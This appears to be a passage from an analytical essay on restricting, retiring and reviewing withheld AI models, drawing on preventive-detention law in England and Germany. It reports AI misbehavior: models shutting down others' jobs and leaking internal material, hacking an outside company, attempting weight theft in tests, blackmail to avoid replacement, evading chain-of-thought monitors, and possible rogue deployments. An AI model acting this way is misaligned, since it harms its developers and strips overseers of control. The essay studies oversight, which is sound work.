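The number of such models seems to be growing. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, a report for Axios, cites more than two dozen sources on debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be safely released. Some people want to reserve future models for internal use, while others want to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous and "many" is vague, so the report is better evidence that the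 debate exists than of how most employees see it.

OpenAI responded by pointing to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, but this doesn't address the concern about models it never releases. Anthropic's spokesperson responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is also responsible for how it uses models itself. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.

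Anthropic is right about this, partly because a model withheld from the public can still have access to the company's own systems. In its assessment of Mythos Preview's alignment risks, Anthropic writes that it was using the model heavily for coding, generating data and work as an agent while withholding it from the public. It warns that a model with this kind of access could tamper with an organization's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research. A withheld model could in this way introduce faults into later models that the company does release.

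The other reason is that a company's internal safeguards may be weaker than those on its products. In July, during OpenAI's internal testing, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model hacked Hugging Face, an outside company (MacRumors, 2026). OpenAI later said its tests indicated that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. That is reassuring about the products, but it means that internal testing, the more dangerous setting, had weaker protection.

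OpenAI has since tightened its internal rules. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the weights and monitoring of everything the model does, alongside the alignment test before internal use.

Anthropic had introduced a similar check for Mythos Preview. For 24 hours, only a small group could use the model as an agent, while specialists ran about a dozen kinds of test. For example, they replayed a week of real coding requests and tried to get the model to steal its own weights. They found no sign of coherent misaligned goals, and the first version went into internal use on 24 February. Staff then saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single test job, and it shut down all similar jobs, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another,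 it published internal technical material on a public website while preparing code for a colleague.

The 24-hour check missed the most concerning instances of this behavior, partly because they were rare and tended to appear in very long tasks, which Anthropic's automated tests do not imitate well. Anthropic found them only when staff used the model under monitoring. It adjusted the training several times in response and considers the final version greatly improved.

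The best argument for allowing some internal use of a suspect model is that the developer can learn things that no short test would reveal. This justifies a limited trial, with close monitoring and few permissions. It hardly justifies giving the model free access to the company's whole codebase. If a developer thinks a model is too misaligned for customers, it should at least give its own staff the safeguards that customers would have had.

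### Ending internal use

To end internal use, a developer has to cut off automated systems as well as people, because other programs may use the model to review code, grade answers or write training data. Training may have to stop too, since a model takes actions while it learns. According to Beaumont, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models in September and said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

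Ending internal use stops new misbehavior, but the code and data the model has already produced remain. If the developer is worried about sabotage, someone has to check that work, and there may be a lot of it. The developer also can't study the fault unless it lets a few researchers run the model on an isolated computer. That exception seems worth making in nearly every case.

### Deletion, and keeping the weights

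A model that nobody runs can't misbehave, so deleting it adds safety only by preventing someone from stealing the weights or the company from deciding to run it again. If a copy has already leaked, deletion won't stop others from running it. Deletion also destroys the best evidence about whether the forecast was right.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of every model that sees significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic calls this a low-cost step. Keeping models available to customers is expensive, because the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models.

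Anthropic promises to keep retired models' weights partly for safety, hoping that models will be less likely to resist retirement if it isn't final. In a fictional test, Claude Opus 4 received emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair, and made this threat in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing its values. The test was artificial because its designers left the model no other way to avoid replacement. Anthropic cites no test of whether its promise makes models less likely to resist, and a model might object to being switched off even if its weights are kept.

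The more solid benefit of the promise is that it makes shutdown reversible. After a false alarm, the developer has lost some months of use but still has the model. The developer can therefore reasonably shut a model down on evidence that would not justify deleting it.

Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the whole retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The process includes an interview in which staff record any preferences the model expresses, without promising to act on them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic exempted Opus 3 from its usual full shutdown because the model was popular, but made no similar commitment for later models, so most models are preserved only in storage.

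The promise lasts only as long as Anthropic does, though Mowshowitz suggests in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the company could arrange for someone else to take over the weights if it closed. The promise also doesn't cover a model that Anthropic cancels before staff have used it much, which is strange because such a model is the most likely to be cancelled on a prediction alone.

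If a developer keeps the weights of a dangerous model, someone could steal them. Encrypted storage that isn't connected to any network reduces that risk, and deletion makes sense only if the developer can't protect the weights well enough. A thief could retrain the model to do anything, so that decision depends on how much damage the model is capable of, and its behavior in alignment tests matters little.

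## How should a restriction be reviewed and ended?

A developer that keeps a withheld model's weights can reverse its decision later, but only if someone reviews it. Preventive detention has often gone wrong at the review stage. England and Wales created a sentence that many prisoners had no practical way to finish, and Germany kept people detained after the legal limit had passed.

### Imprisonment for public protection

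Courts in England and Wales began passing sentences of imprisonment for public protection (IPP) in 2005. The Week's *IPPs* traces the idea partly to the outcry over the murder of eight-year-old Sarah Payne in 2000 by a man who had been released early from a prison sentence for abducting another girl. IPP sentences covered 96 serious violent and sexual offenses and applied to offenders who weren't eligible for a life sentence. The judge set a tariff, the minimum time the offender had to serve as punishment. After that, the offender could leave prison only when the Parole Board was satisfied that protecting the public no longer required his imprisonment.

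The Board usually wanted to see that a prisoner had completed courses meant to reduce his risk. Ministers had expected far fewer of these sentences, so there weren't enough places on the courses. A prisoner with a short tariff could reach the end of it without a chance to show that he was safe. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled, in *James, Wells and Lee v. the United Kingdom*, that Britain had detained three such men arbitrarily while they waited for courses. Completing a course was also weaker evidence of reduced risk than it seemed. In 2017 the Ministry of Justice found that 10% of the men who had taken its main course for sex offenders committed another sexual offense, compared with 8% of similar men who hadn't.

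Parliament abolished the IPP sentence in 2012, but not for people already serving it. Courts had passed it 8,711 times, according to Justice Inspectorates (2023). *Ending the detention of people on IPP sentences* (2025), a report by the prison reform charity the Howard League, counts 1,045 people who had never been released by the end of 2024, 99% of them past their minimum terms. Five had minimum terms of less than six months and had served at least 22 times those terms.

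The sentence continues even after release from prison. A released prisoner remains on licence, and the authorities can recall him if he breaks its conditions or seems to be becoming dangerous. The government gave the UK Parliament the figures below for 2024 and 2025. Those for 2026 come from a minister's letter summarized in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Lord Timpson, Minister for Prisons, Probation and Reducing Reoffending* (2026).

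| IPP prisoners on 31 March | Never released | Recalled | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 1,180 | 1,616 | 2,796 |
| 2025 | 1,012 | 1,532 | 2,544 |
| 2026 | 896 | 1,433 | 2,329 |

The Victims and Prisoners Act 2024 shortened licences and made many of them expire automatically. Beyond the Vote, summarising a later letter, reports that the Act ended 1,742 licences on 1 November 2024. Over the year to March 2026, the number of people never released fell by only 116. The comparison is a little unfair, because the people whose licences ended were already living outside prison without trouble, but it does show that restrictions end much faster by default than when each case requires proof.

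The government also reports that recalls fell by 31%, from 619 in 2024 to 426 in 2025, but there were far fewer people to recall. The number of people on licence in the community had more than halved during 2024, from 3,018 to 1,376.

More reforms followed in 2026. Since 1 June, the Sentencing Act 2026 has sped up reviews of the remaining licences. Inside Time's *New Imprisonment for Public Protection (IPP) Annual Report and Action Plan* describes extra money for psychological assessments and a trial of advocates to support prisoners. None of this seems to change the test that a prisoner who has never been released must pass. The Ministry of Justice projects that at least 520 of these never-released prisoners will still be in prison in March 2030, according to The Independent's *Secret prison documents shows government plan to tackle IPP scandal will fail*.

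JURIST's *UN experts warn UK IPP sentences continue to cause severe psychological harm* reports a call to resentence everyone still subject to IPP. Most would get a fixed term, and many would have to be released at once, including some who are dangerous. The Howard League proposes a milder plan, in which the Parole Board would set a release date within the next two years and say what had to happen first. This seems better, because the Board could no longer simply refuse release and would have to decide when to release someone and how to prepare for it.

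### *M. v. Germany*

German courts can order preventive detention to follow a prison sentence. In 1986 a court sentenced a man known as M. to five years in prison for attempted murder and robbery, followed by preventive detention. At the time, the law limited a first period of preventive detention to ten years. In 1998 parliament removed the limit, even for people already detained, so M. remained in detention after his ten years ended in 2001.

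In *Case of M. v. Germany* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the extra years violated M.'s right to liberty. The trial court could have ordered only ten years, so the extra ones no longer followed from his conviction. The risk that he would offend again did not justify holding him either, because the feared crimes were not "sufficiently concrete and specific" (quoted in DW's *Preventive detention*, 2009). ECBA's *Short Presentation of an Application and it's success at the ECHR* explains that the extension also broke the rule against imposing a heavier penalty than the one in force at the time of the crime.

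Germany had argued that preventive detention isn't a penalty. The European Court of Human Rights looked at M.'s actual conditions. He was held in an ordinary prison, with small privileges such as wearing his own clothes, and was given little help toward release. The U.S. Supreme Court had been more willing to accept a state's label in *Hendricks*, where the conditions were fairly similar.

German courts resisted at first. In a case on the legal database Lexploria, a regional court decided in May 2010 that M.'s victory did not automatically free another detainee. The detainee was willing to continue his therapy, but his prison couldn't offer him any.

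In May 2011 Germany's Constitutional Court declared the rules on preventive detention unconstitutional and gave parliament two years to replace them. It required life in detention to be clearly different from life in prison. Treatment had to begin during the prison sentence, so that detention might never become necessary, and a court had to review each case at least once a year. By the end of 2011 the state had to release anyone whose detention it had extended retroactively, unless the person had a mental disorder and was at high risk of committing the most serious violent or sexual crimes.

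The German law that took effect in 2013 addresses the problem that trapped IPP prisoners. If the state isn't offering a detainee adequate treatment, a court can give the state up to six months to provide it, and must release him on probation if the state fails to do so. German law also shifts the presumption toward release after ten years. Until then, a court releases a detainee only if it expects him not to offend again. After that, it must end the detention unless there is a danger that he will seriously harm someone.

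These rules don't prevent the state from ending a detention in name only. In *Incompatible Contrasts?*, Merkel mentions psychiatric wards as a much-discussed alternative after M.'s case. In another case on Lexploria, the courts ended a man's preventive detention in November 2011 and ordered his provisional detention under the Therapy Detention Act, a new law for offenders with mental disorders. Conversely, a developer could end a restriction by giving much the same model a new version number.

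### Proof of safety or an expiry date

A restriction that ends only on proof of safety may never end, because the proof may be impossible or someone else may control the means of getting it. A restriction that expires by default will sometimes end while the danger remains. The German rule is a compromise. It makes sense for people because they lose more the longer they are held and usually become less violent with age, but neither reason applies to a model in storage.

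A withheld model should probably stay withheld by default. An IPP prisoner depended on the state for the courses he needed, but a developer has the model, the tests and the money to improve both. It also has a commercial reason to hurry, which a parole board doesn't. The developer is therefore unlikely to forget a valuable model, but it might forget a restriction that nobody profits from lifting, such as a ban on outside researchers studying the model.

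Expiry dates suit smaller measures. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release, while it improved its security and monitoring. OpenAI's largest planned training run remains on hold while the company gathers "more evidence of alignment". Making a restriction depend on evidence is more sensible when the danger is serious, but an outsider could not check whether OpenAI had met a standard of "more evidence".

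Every restriction could have a fixed review date, which is different from an expiry date. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. Extending this commitment to models it has withheld would take little work.

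### What result would clear a withheld model

GPT-6.1 Astra failed to stay within its authorized scope and to report properly what it had done. To clear it, OpenAI would need to state in advance the acceptable rate of each fault, in which situations, and over how many trials. If the company sets the rate after seeing the results, it can always choose one the model meets.

A review needs enough trials that a safe model is likely to pass. Suppose a model must show a lower rate of severe flags than GPT-6 Astra had in the replayed coding tasks, which was 34 in 54,218, or 0.063%. By the rule of three, about 4,800 tasks without a single flag would show this. But a model with half GPT-6 Astra's rate would average 1.5 flags in 4,800 tasks, so it would fail this test 78% of the time. The test would have the same problem as IPP, in that most safe candidates couldn't pass it. With all 54,218 tasks,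 the same model would produce about 17 flags and would pass more than nine times in ten.

A dangerous model is more likely to pass a retest by luck if the developer can keep trying. If it has a 10% chance of passing each time, and the developer makes small changes and tries ten times, the chance of at least one pass is 65%. The developer should set the number of attempts in advance, or at least publish the failures along with the pass.

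An explanation of why the model failed should not be enough by itself to end a restriction. GPT-6 Astra often suspected that AISI's exercise was simulated, but AISI's Robert Kirk said that it also attacked "targets it stated were real" (quoted in Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). If a developer thinks that suspicion caused the misbehavior, it can test this by making the exercise more convincing.

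The test should also grade the model's actions and not rely mainly on its written reasoning. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read the chain of thought, at least in some tests.

### Whether the old test still works after retraining

Repeating the test that found a fault is usually much less reliable after the model has been retrained, because retraining can hide the fault from that test. A model that passes may only have learned the test's examples, though a failure would still show that the repair hadn't worked.

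GPT-6 Astra's results illustrate the difficulty. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the model improved most on tests related to the Hugging Face incident. One was the honeypot test. In another, an outside agent posted bad instructions on a message board, and the share of runs in which the model followed them fell from 52% to zero. In more realistic work settings, GPT-6 Astra was only two to three times better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

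We would expect that pattern if OpenAI had trained the model to avoid one known disaster, but we would also expect it without that training, because tests built from an old model's failures make its successor look better than it is. The critique goes too far in calling the misalignment in realistic settings comparable, since halving a fault is a real improvement. But the smaller figure is the better guide to how GPT-6 Astra behaves in a new situation.

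To help deal with this, OpenAI revised the system card six days after the release to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. Half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks came from a held-out attacker, an automated system that had supplied no training data. A developer could treat a withheld model the same way by splitting the failed test in two before any retraining, using one half for the repair and keeping the other sealed until the repaired model is tested. If the model then misbehaves in 1% of the first half and 15% of the second, it has mostly memorized the examples.

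The sealed half of the questions also becomes a less reliable test with repeated use. Each time the developer looks at the result and adjusts the training, the developer learns a little about what scores well on those questions, even if the model never sees them. After a few rounds, the developer needs new questions, ideally from someone who had no part in the repair.

### Who decides

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns a group of company leaders to recommend safeguards, which OpenAI's top management can approve or reject. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. Everyone involved answers to the company that earns money from releasing the model.

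Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, but he doesn't think any private company should make this decision. He notes that the news came a day before the company's developer conference, that some users promised to switch to Anthropic, and that a competitor might not be as careful. He also doubts that OpenAI would always be open about problems, because it apparently didn't tell officials for weeks after its agents accessed Australian government medical data.

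OpenAI cancelled the model at some cost to itself, which is decent evidence that it can be trusted to impose a restriction but weaker evidence that it can be trusted to lift one. Lifting a restriction brings in money, and the company would choose the retest, the pass mark and the number of attempts. If the model failed four times and then passed, outsiders might hear only about the pass.

Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. A regulator might be too cautious, since officials would take the blame for a disaster but little for a delay. That would be a serious objection to imprisoning a person, but it matters less when the restriction is on a software product.

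The closest thing so far to a regular outside review is voluntary. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the review to be repeated regularly, whether or not a release is due. That would suit withheld models well, since a review tied to releases would never cover them. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

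The companies could not veto the public report, but they could redact their own non-public information, and any of them could have left partway through without the public knowing. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. A reviewer in that position can still find out a lot, but shouldn't make the final decision on whether a company may release a model that the company once considered too dangerous.

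A better division of authority would let the developer impose a restriction alone, immediately and on weak evidence, but require an outsider's agreement to lift it. German law treats release from detention similarly, since a court rather than the prison decides when a detainee leaves.

### Checking a forecast about a model nobody released

A developer never sees how a withheld model would have behaved with customers, but it can get some evidence by running the model without releasing it. Four methods look promising, though developers have tried most of them only on models they later released.

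| Method | Models that were later released | Withheld models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited use with measurement | Done inside OpenAI and Anthropic | Only proposed |
| Replay of real conversations | Done and checked, for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | Possible, but no published check |
| Comparison with a released sibling | No published example as a check on forecasts | Only proposed |
| Published predictions, scored later | Done for GPT-5.4 | Only proposed |

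In a limited release, a few hundred consenting customers could use the withheld model under close monitoring. Software would assign each task at random to that model or to one already on the market, because customers who chose for themselves might save their hardest or safest work for the new model and spoil the comparison. If the model attempted a dangerous action, the software could block it and record the attempt. If the forecast were 135 severe flags per 100,000 tasks, 10,000 tasks given to the withheld model should produce 13 or 14. Three would suggest that the forecast was too high, although customers who volunteer may be unusually careful.

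Replay can test a withheld model without releasing it to customers. OpenAI could take the conversations people had with GPT-6 Astra in October and November and have GPT-6.1 Astra write the replies. This would show roughly how the new model would have behaved in the weeks it was supposed to be on sale. Williams and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4 after its release to find out where their errors came from. But a withheld model has no real replies to compare with the simulated ones, so errors in the simulated environment would remain. Each replay also stops after one reply, although the researchers found in early experiments that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

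Outsiders could run a similar replay with public conversations if the developer gave them access to the model. They might also need its chain of thought. Williams and colleagues' forecasts of misaligned behavior from public data were off by an average factor of 2.5 with the chain of thought and 3.1 without it, though the difference could be due to chance.

A released sibling, meaning a model built from the same base, can reveal errors in the forecasting method. Suppose the developer forecasts 20 lies per 100,000 replies for the sibling and 60 for the withheld model. If the sibling's rate with customers turns out to be 30, the developer should probably raise the other forecast by half too, to 90. This assumes that the method errs in the same way for both models, which is least likely for a fault that only one of them has. OpenAI may have a suitable pair in GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Astra,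 but it would have to confirm that they share a base. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers Terra and includes tests of whether it heeds warnings and avoids deceiving users.

A developer that publishes its predictions in advance can't adjust them after seeing the results. Before looking at GPT-5.4's results, Williams and colleagues also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behavior would appear in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies, and their later audit found none. But their method can score a forecast only if the model is released. If a developer releases only the models it expects to behave well, its record will contain only favorable forecasts, and nobody will learn how often its predictions of misbehavior were wrong. To measure that, the developer would have to publish predictions for the withheld models too, and state beforehand which trial, replay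 or sibling model will count as the result.
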